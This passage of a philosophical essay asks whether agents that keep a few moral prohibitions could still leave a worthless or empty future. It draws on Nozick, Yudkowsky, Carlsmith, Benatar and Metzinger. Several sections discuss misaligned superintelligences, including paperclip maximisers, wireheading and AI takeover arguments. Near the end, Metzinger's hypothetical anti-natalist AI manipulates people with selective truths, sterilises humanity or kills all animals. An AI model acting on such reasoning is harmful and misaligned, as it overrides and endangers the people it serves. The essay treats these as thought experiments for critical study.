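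The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He regarded rights as *side constraints*, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, and contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise total rights violations. Lecture notes from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff who must either execute one innocent person or let rioters kill ten. A sheriff who wanted to minimise violations would carry out the execution, but one who accepted the right to life as a side constraint would have to refuse. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, traces his view to the idea that each person is separate and unique, so nobody may use another without consent.

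Side constraints leave the final goal open, as the four premises describe. A goal of minimising violations does not, because it ranks futures, including permitted ones, and it ranks them in an unwelcome order. Even a flourishing civilisation would have some lying and murder, so founding one would add to the total number of violations, although the founder would have broken no rule. The silent factories and the untouched cosmos would add none, and neither would the repeated bliss, if it involved no one who could lie or kill. An agent that wanted as few violations as possible would therefore rank the civilisation below all three. If it also slightly preferred more widgets, it would build the silent factories.

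Perhaps the agent should instead minimise violations per person, which would give it no reason to prevent people from existing merely because some might do wrong. But it would also have no reason to want a civilisation, since a trillion honest people would score no better than one.

Minimising violations could even lead an agent to commit them. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) makes a similar point about minimising suffering. He is replying to Popper's suggestion that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Since people would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on this view the ruler ought to use it. Smart thinks we would rightly call this wicked, and suggests that a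 utilitarian could explain why by pointing to the happiness in the lives the ruler would cut short.

Popper also proposed two other principles, which Smart abbreviates as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". The second seems to forbid a ruler from killing everyone, but Smart answers that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. He also thinks that anyone who took the aim of minimising suffering seriously would let it override the other two principles. Smart grants Popper's point that people agree more readily on evils than on goods. Relying on that agreement is risky, though, because people could agree completely that suffering is evil and still have to explain why the ruler shouldn't use the weapon.

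The same problem arises for theories that give weight to happiness. Traditional utilitarianism aims at the greatest sum of well-being minus suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) imagines a paradise without suffering, in which someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who had slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Knutsson argues that such cases are at least as damaging as Smart's.

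If Knutsson is right, the mistake is to decide whether to kill people by comparing totals, whatever those totals measure. A side constraint against killing would protect people in both cases. An agent that accepted this constraint and otherwise tried to minimise suffering would not use the ruler's weapon. But it would rank the silent factories as equal to the happiest civilisation without suffering, and above any civilisation in which people still had toothache. Its harm-preventing ideal gives it no reason to want anyone to exist.

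### Forbidding every contribution to harm

A prohibition on every causal contribution to harm, however indirect, also leaves an agent with almost no choices, even if the agent isn't trying to minimise anything.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, explain how much this could rule out. Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays some other drivers. One of them was going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who will affect the timing of other conceptions. Some of the people who exist because of the trip will cause fatal car crashes, and others will take the place of people who would have caused them. Over time, the woman may have caused and prevented thousands of deaths, perhaps millions.

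She can't foresee any of these effects, and has no more reason to expect harm than benefit. If harms and benefits counted equally, she could regard them as balancing out. But many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons to give someone an equal benefit. This is why they would not run over one person on the way to rescuing five.

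MacAskill and Mogensen compare the woman to someone with a pair of enchanted dice. If she rolls them, she gets a dollar. A total below the average saves a life, but any other total kills someone. Most people who accept the two asymmetries would say she should not roll. Yet driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble, and so is nearly everything else she might do, so she should apparently do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting still. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the views that lead to it.

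It is surprisingly hard to say what has gone wrong. If we excuse the woman from responsibility for harms that come about through other people's free choices, we also excuse an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator. Nor is it enough to say that the chain of causes is too complicated to trace. Suppose a magician invites her to press a button on a mysterious machine and warns her that a man in the front row will die if she does. If she presses it, she has killed him, even if the machine has millions of parts and nobody knows how it works.

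*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses the suggestion that constraints should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. This would allow a woman to drive to get milk even if her trip led to distant deaths, because those deaths play no part in her plan. However, it would not by itself explain why she may not run someone over as a side effect of rushing to save five others, and most people who believe in constraints want to rule that out too.

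Unruh (2023) offers a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. Unruh argues that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour, judged in advance, does not raise anyone's risk of harm. As far as the woman can tell, her trip is as likely to help any given future person as to hurt them, so she is permitted to go.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject the related idea that an act is permissible if it lowers everyone's risk of death. They imagine a town that could buy an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of passengers. They think it would be wrong for the town to buy it, even though doing so might lower everyone's risk of death. Intuitions about this case may not be reliable enough to settle the matter. Towns already buy ordinary ambulances, which occasionally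 hit pedestrians, because they save more people than they kill, though nobody designs them to hit anyone.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to escape paralysis. Their argument assumes that the effects a person can foresee are tiny compared with those she can't. That assumption fails when she is trying to improve the whole long-run future, for instance by reducing the risk of a pandemic that would kill everyone, so such work can be permissible. But they write that to escape paralysis, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", which leaves no room for ordinary errands.

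A rule against contributing to harm doesn't settle what would make the future good for posterity, or whether there should be any posterity, even though it may seem to lead to a positive ideal. When MacAskill and Mogensen explain why consequentialists should care so much about preventing extinction, they assume that adding flourishing lives makes an outcome better. That assumption is a positive ideal, and it doesn't follow from the rule.

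The paralysis also depends on having other people nearby. MacAskill and Mogensen consider someone who seals herself in a bomb shelter in Utah, where she could be as busy as she liked without disturbing anyone. But she would disturb the world by buying the shelter, travelling there and stocking it with food. A machine already alone in a distant galaxy could cover every planet with silent factories and contribute to no harm, because nobody would be there to suffer any. If it founded a flourishing civilisation instead, it would contribute to every murder the citizens committed, so a strict reading of the prohibition would rule out the civilisation but allow the factories.

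## The view that a permitted future can contain almost nothing of worth

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail. Those goals would also have to include what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to improve their morals. He thinks the future could be worthless even if the agents in charge shared nearly all our values. Yudkowsky isn't writing about prohibitions in particular, but four prohibitions are a very small part of human morality, so agents could agree on them and still lack almost everything he thinks they need.

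Yudkowsky imagines a critic who finds this bigoted. She argues that a galactic civilisation of beings unlike us might find great value in its own goals, and she sees no reason to impose ours on it. He answers that he would welcome such a civilisation, including pleasures he can't imagine and life stories he could never understand. But he thinks we would get it only if things went right, and that the likely alternative is something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. The critic overlooks this because she pictures only aliens she would like. Her wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't share it.

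Yudkowsky concludes that valuable things appear because someone who values them acts to create them. This is too strong as a general rule, since natural selection produced joy and friendship without valuing either, and a widget-maximiser might found a civilisation if people were the best way to make widgets. But natural selection was slow and wasteful, and a superintelligence that pursued its goal efficiently would be much less likely to produce valuable things by accident.

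### Three minds that each lack one value

Yudkowsky thinks human value has several dimensions, and that for some of them, losing just that one would make the whole future worthless. He gives three examples.

The first is an *endless replay*. A mind has almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one extremely good experience and repeats it until the end of time.

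The replay lacks the ideal of novelty, but it need not break any rule on the sample list. Nobody suffers, because the experience is as good as the mind can make it. Nobody has to die if the mind sets itself up where nobody lives. The mind is not a slave, since it is pursuing its own goal, and nobody deceives it, since it may know that it has had this experience a trillion times. If it had to erase its memory before each replay, someone might argue that a person died each time, but a mind that never gets bored has no need to forget.

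Yudkowsky's next example is a mind that has *feelings without objects*. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He says the mind has become "its own experience machine", an allusion to Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank.

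This mind doesn't suffer, kill anyone or serve a master, but it is less clear whether it breaks the rule against deception. A company that put people into such machines without telling them would have deceived them, but this mind arranges its own experiences, so it breaks the rule only if the rule covers self-deception. Even a rule against self-deception might do little to prevent this future, because feelings don't always need false beliefs. People cry at films while knowing that the characters are invented. The mind lacks contact with reality, the ideal of actually discovering, loving and helping.

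The *unconscious discoverer* has the opposite problem. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a thing is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it is, the discoverer can't suffer, and someone who thinks that only conscious beings are persons would also say that nobody could kill or enslave it. It couldn't deceive anyone if no one else were there. If the last conscious beings died naturally, the result is an empty future that breaks none of the four rules but lacks the ideal of conscious enjoyment.

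### What three theories of well-being imply

Whether these futures are worthless depends partly on what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only how pleasant a person's experiences are, while objective list theorists also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. On a *preference-satisfaction theory*, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, even if she never learns that she got it.

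Suppose a woman plants an orchard and then moves abroad. The orchard thrives, but she never hears about it. A hedonist would say this makes no difference to how well her life goes. A preference theorist would say her life goes better if she wanted the trees to thrive, and an objective list theorist would say it goes better if achievement is on the list.

Hedonists could regard the endless replay as the best future possible. If the finest experience gives 100 units of pleasure for a certain amount of energy and the next finest gives 99, switching from the finest to the next finest loses a unit. They might even be glad that the mind lacks boredom, since boredom stops people from enjoying the best thing again. They would think feelings without objects as good as feelings with objects, if the two felt the same, and perhaps better because a real friend takes more energy than an imaginary one.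 But they would see no value in the unconscious discoverer, since it feels nothing.

On a preference theory, how well each mind is doing depends on what it wants. The replaying mind wants its replay, so it is doing very well. A mind that only feels as though it has helped a friend is doing well if it wanted just the feeling, but badly, without knowing it, if it wanted to help. If having a goal is enough for having preferences, the unconscious discoverer is also doing well, but so is a paperclip maximiser. Anyone who finds that absurd should hold that preferences require consciousness as well as a goal. A preference theorist might also count what the last humans wanted. If they hoped their successors would explore the galaxy, the endless replay would frustrate that wish.

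Objective list theorists would find the most to regret. The mind in the endless replay may feel great pleasure, but it never learns anything or makes a friend. The mind whose feelings have no objects lacks knowledge and love, though it feels as if it has both. The discoverer might have knowledge, if an unconscious system can know things, but it is doubtful that this knowledge would be good for anyone.

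| Future | Missing ideal | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless replay | Novelty | Excellent | Good, if the mind wants it | Barren |
| Feelings without objects | Contact with reality | Excellent | Good only if the mind wants just the feelings | Barren |
| Unconscious discoverer | Conscious enjoyment | Worthless | Worthless, unless goals without consciousness count | Worthless, unless knowledge has value without a knower who feels |

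None of these theories clearly supports Yudkowsky in all three cases. The objective list theory comes closest, but even its supporters would normally say that the endless replay has lost several goods and kept one. Trillions of years of delight might be worth a great deal, though far less than the best feasible future. The replay would then be worthless only in the relative sense, if at all. Yudkowsky means something stronger, since he describes a future "whose loss you wouldn't mourn".

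He can reach that verdict only if the goods depend on one another, so that pleasure without variety is worth almost nothing. Value would then behave like a product, where one zero makes the total zero. He doesn't fully defend this in the essay, and says the argument relies on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. Many people will share his reaction to the replay. But a parent who would hate to see her daughter spend eternity on one perfect afternoon might still prefer that to her daughter never having existed, which is hard to explain if the afternoon has no value.

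### Why a superintelligence might never get bored

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind might never get tired of repetition, and that people who expect it to are confusing two reasons for trying new things. A man who moves to a new town might try six bakeries to find the best bread. If he cared only about bread, he would then go to the best one every day for the rest of his life. Most people would eventually want a change even if they expected worse bread, because they also value novelty for its own sake.

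Yudkowsky traces this taste for novelty to natural selection. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and they evolved an emotion that led them to explore, rather than a way to calculate when exploring was worthwhile. The emotion persists even when exploring no longer helps. Another mind could do the calculation without having the emotion.

Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips a day. A day of research would cost it 100 paperclips, and would have a one in a thousand chance of finding a method that makes one more each day. With *T* days left, the research gains *T*/1000 paperclips on average, so it pays only if

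*T* / 1000 > 100

or if the agent has more than 100,000 days left, about 274 years. An agent with billions of years ahead of it therefore has good reason to experiment at first. But there is presumably a limit to how efficiently anyone can make paperclips, and near that limit there is little left to find. If the search took a million years out of ten billion, the agent would spend 99.99% of its time repeating the best method it had found. Even its period of discovery might disappoint us, since it would be looking for better ways to bend wire and not for better music.

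Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that competition would prevent this. An agent that stopped exploring would fall behind inventive rivals, and there would always be something to learn as long as those rivals kept changing their methods. Animals seem to offer some support. Parrots and dogs, which have to learn a lot, become distressed when they have nothing to do, while a spider can wait in its web for days. Perhaps any mind that had to survive among clever competitors would be curious.

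The objection is strongest while several agents compete on roughly equal terms, and it has little force if one agent wins or the rivals agree to stop. The sample list would make the competition less harsh, because agents that kept to it could not kill or enslave those who fell behind. They could still compete for energy and territory, but a dull agent might keep its part of the galaxy indefinitely.

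Competition rewards useful exploration whether or not anyone enjoys it, so an unconscious mind that makes discoveries might compete very well. If feelings of wonder used energy and added nothing to performance, competition would favour minds that lacked them.

*Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay by a writer who uses the name JDP, gives a more modern reason to expect boredom. Language models generate text by predicting what comes next. Once they have repeated a word, they become more likely to repeat it again, and they can get stuck in a loop. JDP thinks any useful AI agent will need some mechanism to break such loops, and that human boredom may be much the same mechanism working over longer periods. He puts the chance that AI successors would get bored at 90%, but accepts that we wouldn't value every version of boredom.

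This is a good reason to expect agents to notice when they are stuck, but the paperclip maximiser isn't stuck. It repeats its best method because nothing else would make more paperclips, and a mechanism that interrupted it would only reduce its output. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* similarly argues that a self-aware paperclip maximiser could learn, cooperate and avoid loops while still maximising paperclips.

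### What one missing value does to the odds

JDP also estimates the chances of other traits that Yudkowsky cares about. He gives 80% to AI successors being conscious, 90% to there being several of them, 99% to their caring about one another and 90% to their continuing to seek out new things to learn. He gives 80% to their avoiding *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. He argues that agents that wirehead can't finish long tasks, so developers will have to solve the problem early. If he is right, commercial pressure would make feelings without objects less likely.

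Together with boredom, this gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

JDP lowers his estimate to about a third because the list is incomplete. He then multiplies the chances that each trait is absent and gets about four in ten million, which he treats as the probability of a future that keeps nothing of value.

Several commenters object to that last step. If Yudkowsky is right, losing just one of the six traits may be enough to make a future worthless. On JDP's own figures, the chance of losing at least one is about 54%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, and the difference comes almost entirely from whether the remaining traits keep their value when one is missing.

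The result also depends on which traits are counted. JDP gives even odds that AI successors would feel that they choose freely, but leaves this out of the multiplication because he doesn't think a valuable future requires it. Yudkowsky includes free choice among the things he wants from the future. Including it in the multiplication would reduce the result from 46% to 23%.

All these figures are rough guesses, and one commenter notes that multiplying them assumes the traits are independent. If the traits tended to occur together, the chance of getting all six could be as high as 80%. The traits might also not last. Another commenter argues that a superintelligence that was conscious but didn't value its consciousness would eventually get rid of it.

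### How much depends on extreme optimisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines a broader claim that readers often take from Yudkowsky, that if a powerful agent pursues even slightly wrong values to the extreme, the result will be worthless. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples are special cases of "slightly wrong", because each removes one value entirely and leaves the rest intact. Omitting an ingredient, such as the yeast in a loaf of bread, can ruin the result even when using a tenth less of another, such as salt, would not.

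Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone began randomly changing an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

The best general argument Carlsmith knows for this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. A teacher might notice that the longer essays in her class are usually better. But if she offered a prize for length, a million words of nonsense could win. Length goes with quality among ordinary essays, but not among all possible strings of words. Similarly, two sets of values might imply the same choices in ordinary life but very different ones for an agent that could rearrange a galaxy.

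If this argument is right, we should expect the agent's favourite future to be about as good, by our standards, as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says the argument is not conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agent's values would differ from ours. It also depends on how good a random arrangement would be. Yudkowsky finds such an arrangement boring. Someone who cared only about avoiding suffering might be content with it, since random matter is mostly rock and gas, which don't suffer.

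Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining an agent that becomes dictator of the universe and then optimises as hard as it can. This assumption matters most for agents with values close to ours. An agent that wanted people to be happy, and was satisfied once they were happy enough, might never replace their lives with a single perfect moment. The assumption matters less for an agent that wants something quite unrelated, such as paperclips, because it would have no reason to create a symphony even if it optimised less hard.

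### Whether other people's futures would be worthless too

If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, we might have to worry about other people's values as well as those of machines. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be happy with endless bliss or with experience machines. If they still felt this way after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as something like paperclip maximisers. Hedonists who disagreed about which pleasures are best might have to regard one another the same way.

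Carlsmith follows this line of thought to an absurd conclusion. A woman's values might change a little after she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, so by this reasoning she could trust nobody with the future except herself at this exact moment. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith believes this, and Carlsmith thinks that many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips.

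One could avoid this conclusion by supposing that humans would converge if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans do have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning, which AI systems may lack, but it is unclear how much similarity would be enough for convergence.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will eventually want. They expect a powerful AI to kill everyone, and they don't expect it to enjoy the world afterwards. They compare happiness to an alien taste for homes that contain a prime number of stones. They think few AIs would choose a future full of happy, free people, just as few species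 would share that taste.

Hanson thinks this argument proves too much. Human culture also changes what people want, often quickly, so the argument would imply that our own distant descendants will be joyless killers. He doubts the claims that joy is rare and that we can learn nothing about later desires from training. He also thinks we might be able to influence AI systems over a long period by rewarding or discouraging what they do. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly worries that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too.

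Hanson's comparison helps show that a change in values need not be a disaster, but not that AI systems would be as safe as human descendants, who would probably still have brains that feel pleasure, boredom and affection. Hanson says joy seems likely to be common, but doesn't explain why an artificial mind would feel it.

When a reader reposted the essay in January 2026, commenters debated whether anyone could have predicted human tastes. Falk Lieder argued that our liking for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because a tongue that detects sugar by a few simple signs will respond to anything that imitates them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. If he is right, we might be able to predict from how a mind developed that its values will change, but not whether it will write poetry or make paperclips.

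Agreed prohibitions would answer only half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If superintelligences refused to kill, the deaths in the title would not happen, but the AIs could still fill the rest of the universe with things that nobody enjoys.

Carlsmith suggests thinking less about finding an agent with perfect values and more about the balance of power. Humans have never all wanted the same thing, and they live together partly because laws and rivals prevent any one person from taking over. But he points out that a balance of power is not enough on its own, because some of the power has to belong to agents who want something good. If one AI made staples and another made drawing pins, they could share the universe peacefully without anyone being better off.

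### Worthless futures and terrible ones

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines *value extinction* as a future in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI controls what happens, guided by values that "all current-day humans would consider worthless". A universe of paperclips would probably meet this demanding definition, but the endless replay would not, because Carlsmith's friends would be delighted with it.

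Sotala and Gloor distinguish value extinction from futures that are worse than nothing. In a simple version of their reasoning, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. A future with 900,000 happy people and a million unhappy ones would score −100,000, worse than a future with nobody in it. The unconscious discoverer would score 0. The endless replay and the feelings without objects would both score above 0 if the minds in them were happy.

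A prohibition on causing gratuitous suffering would rule out many futures with negative scores but permit all three of Yudkowsky's examples. Ruling out those negative futures would be a great achievement, since the worst could contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. But the protection would depend on what agents considered gratuitous. Sotala and Gloor note that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if even more happiness could not be achieved without it. Agents with that view could cause such suffering without thinking they had broken the rule.

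## Views on which an empty future is no loss

Suppose humanity ends as in the story of the happiness machines, with the last people freely choosing to have no children and dying naturally after long and happy lives. But this time the machines that looked after them feel nothing, no other conscious creatures are left, and the cosmos stays lifeless forever. This *childless extinction case* breaks no rule on the sample list either.

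The details matter because most ways for humanity to end would be terrible for other reasons. An asteroid, for example, would kill people who wanted to live. Vinding (2022) describes nearly the same case, a "world of voluntary non-procreation", to separate extinction from violence, violated consent and frustrated preferences. Everyone in this world wants humanity to end this way and thinks it morally best. He finds the intuition that extinction is bad much weaker in this case. Anyone who still has the intuition needs to explain what the world has lost.

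### Making people happy and making happy people

On a *person-affecting view*, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. An empty future is not worse for the last people, who got the lives they wanted. Nor is it worse for the children they might have had, because those children never exist. If it is worse for nobody else, it is no worse than a populated future.

Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defends a view of this kind against the objection that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. He answers that classical utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible, which means only that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A couple without children does not violate this. Narveson later wrote that we are "in favour of making people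 happy, but neutral about making happy people", a remark that Broome (2005) quotes and calls the intuition of neutrality.

Narveson illustrates the point with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be happier. Narveson thinks people make the same mistake when they say that a happy baby increases the general happiness. The baby may delight its parents, but it isn't happier than it was before it existed.

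He also compares having children with making promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as we can. Similarly, we have duties to the people there are, but no duty to create more people. He concludes that a universe with people in it would not, as such, be morally better than one without. He regards a preference for the populated universe as a matter of taste.

The comparison works well for duties but less well for value. A composer has no duty to write a symphony, but writing one might still make the world better. Narveson rules out the possibility that creating happy lives could do the same by assuming that moral reasons must always concern benefits or injuries to people who exist, which his opponents deny.

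Neutrality also needs a restriction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 5, or the same child with a well-being of 10, and the choice would affect nobody else. If adding a child never makes things better or worse, each outcome with the child is as good as the childless one. Those two outcomes must then be equally good, but 10 is plainly better for the child than 5.

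In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) argues, drawing on Broome, that unrestricted neutrality about adding happy people fails when the same person could be created with a better or worse life. She is neutral about adding a happy person only if no available alternative would be better for that person. On her view, creating a child with wellbeing 5, when 10 was possible, is therefore worse than having no child. Applied strictly, this condition could favour an empty cosmos, because the founder of a civilisation could nearly always have done a little more for somebody. Roberts suggests looser versions, such as one that ignores morally impermissible alternatives.

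### Absent pain and absent pleasure

David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, thinks the empty future is better than a populated one and not merely as good. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, relies on four claims:

1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives somebody.

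If a woman had never existed, there would be none of her pain, which is an advantage by the third claim. There would be none of her pleasure either, but by the fourth claim this is no disadvantage, because she would not be there to miss it. Existing therefore has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage to offset it, however pleasant her life is. Even a century of happiness with one brief, minor pain would, on balance, be a harm to her.

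Benatar argues that this asymmetry best explains four judgments that many people accept. The first is that we have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it is strange to have a child for the child's benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but if they never had a child who would have been happy, they cannot regret that for the child's sake. The fourth is that we are sad for distant people who suffer, but needn't be sad that no happy people live on uninhabited planets.

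The judgment about uninhabited planets bears most directly on an empty cosmos, but it may reflect how sympathy works more than what has value. People feel sympathy for someone, and an uninhabited planet has nobody to feel it for. Similarly, the world may be worse without the operas Mozart would have written at fifty, even though we don't feel sorry for them.

Benatar's third claim is also open to question. By calling absent pain "good," he means that it is better than present pain, judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise exist. By the same standard, absent pleasure seems worse than present pleasure. Benatar treats the two differently because he thinks the four judgments require it, so his case depends on no other explanation of them being better. He rejects several alternatives, including Thaddeus Metz's proposal that people may start a life if and only if it would be worth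 continuing. Benatar replies that this merely restates the judgment about duties. But Narveson can explain that judgment without concluding that every life is a harm, so someone could accept the judgment and still regard an empty future as neither better nor worse than a populated one.

### Value as the absence of problems

*Minimalist* views hold that nothing is good except by preventing or reducing something bad. Teo Ajantaival's *Minimalist Axiologies* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2024) sums them up as "the less this, the better", and traces many of them to Buddhist or Epicurean philosophy. Depending on the view, "this" may be suffering, craving, disturbance, unmet needs or frustrated preferences. A lifeless universe contains none of these, so even a paradise free of them could only equal it.

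Minimalist views seem to imply that no life is worth living. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, replies that a life can have great value through its effects on others. A midwife, for example, might prevent far more suffering than she ever experiences. Ajantaival suspects that we find minimalism implausible partly because we can't help thinking of such effects. To exclude them, he asks us to imagine creating a sealed box that never affects anything outside it. On a minimalist view, the box can't have positive value, whatever it contains.

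The box is a useful test because, as with the whole cosmos, nobody outside it can benefit from what happens inside. The midwife's work explains why her existence is good if other people exist, but not why it would be good for anyone to exist at all. Many people would prefer a box containing a happy town to an empty one, but a minimalist has to deny that the town makes the box better.

Ajantaival thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose one world has a million very happy people with a well-being of 100 each. Another has ten million people in torment, at −100 each, and a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The first world's total is 100 million. The second's is

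−1 billion + 1 trillion = 999 billion

On a theory that simply adds up well-being, the world with the torment is therefore better. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Minimalists avoid it because they hold that no number of other lives could compensate for the torment. But someone could also avoid it by holding that happiness never outweighs torment, and that it is still worth having where nobody is tormented. Rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether the last people's happy children would have made the future better.

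### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that studies human values and, out of kindness, adopts anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for humans. He presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He doesn't assume that there are moral facts for the machine to discover, only that it tries to make our own values consistent.

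The machine accepts that joy is good, because we think so. It then finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and almost never reach even a neutral balance over their lives. It also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because people who suffer feel a loss of control and an urgent need for change. Most of us think it more urgent to help them than to make contented people happier. The machine infers that, without noticing, we value reducing suffering above increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings. It thinks humans can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living almost no matter what.

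Metzinger admits that the claim about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people could make it false for themselves through meditation, drugs or changes to the brain. This matters for the childless extinction case, since the last people had good lives and their children might have had good lives too. It is also doubtful that preventing suffering matters more overall just because it is more urgent. When a fire alarm interrupts a concert, responding to it is more urgent than continuing the music, even though the hall was built for music.

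Metzinger writes that the machine "decides to act benevolently" but leaves open how. He notes that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing anyone, and pictures the machine gently trying to persuade us. If it argued honestly and people then chose to have no children, it would respect every prohibition on the sample list, and the result would be close to the childless extinction case.

Other methods are harder to judge. A machine that understands our biases better than we do could lead us to almost any outcome by choosing which truths to tell us, and agents who all prohibit deception might disagree about whether this is deception. Secretly putting a contraceptive in the water supply would be deception on most accounts. Openly sterilising everyone would involve no deception or killing, and it isn't clearly enslavement. Many people would grieve, but the machine could argue that their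 grief served a sufficient purpose and so wasn't gratuitous. This would more clearly violate Gert's longer list, which includes rules against disabling people and depriving them of freedom.

If the machine killed everyone painlessly, as Smart's ruler would, it would break the rule against killing persons. That rule does not protect animals that are not persons, so the machine could painlessly kill them all, which would solve what Metzinger regards as a lasting problem of wild animal suffering. It could then watch every planet to make sure that nothing conscious evolved again.

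### A beautiful world that nobody sees

Someone could also accept an empty future because they think it would be valuable in itself. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagines two worlds. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen or will ever see either world. Moore still thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

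Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who claimed in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human being could contemplate it. Sidgwick's followers can explain why Moore's example of a beautiful world that nobody sees is tempting. Anyone who imagines that world pictures what it looks like, so it is hard to imagine it without an observer.

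Moore can distinguish between futures that are equal on a person-affecting view. If machines covered every planet with ugly factories after the last people died, nobody would be worse off, but Moore could still say the universe had become worse. His concern for beauty is a positive ideal, even though it can be satisfied where nobody is conscious.

But Moore doesn't support the view that extinction would be no loss. Later in *Principia Ethica*, he says that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and that this enjoyment and personal affection are by far the most valuable things we know. By *Ethics* (1912), he doubted that anything could be good without some feeling or consciousness. A person could see no loss in an empty cosmos on Moore's grounds only if they valued untouched nature at least as much as everything people could add to it.

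### Happy lives that never happen

Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. On the *total view*, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so every happy life that is never lived is a loss. If a trillion people could each have had a life worth 50 units of well-being, an empty future falls short by 50 trillion units, even though nobody would exist to notice the loss.

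Derek Parfit reasoned similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last a billion years.

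Vinding replies with a dilemma. Suppose pressing a button would force the people in his world to have children and lead to countless happy generations. If happy lives matter as much as the total view claims, pressing the button seems right, but most people would find that appalling. If pressing it is wrong, Vinding thinks happy lives can't matter very much, since countless generations of them don't justify overriding the wishes of one generation.

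As Vinding intends, the dilemma is a serious problem for people who judge acts only by their results. It is less serious for someone who also accepts side constraints. A sheriff who refuses to execute one innocent person to save ten others can still think the ten matter. Similarly, forcing people to have children could be wrong even if the future would be far better with the children in it.

### Counting misery but not joy

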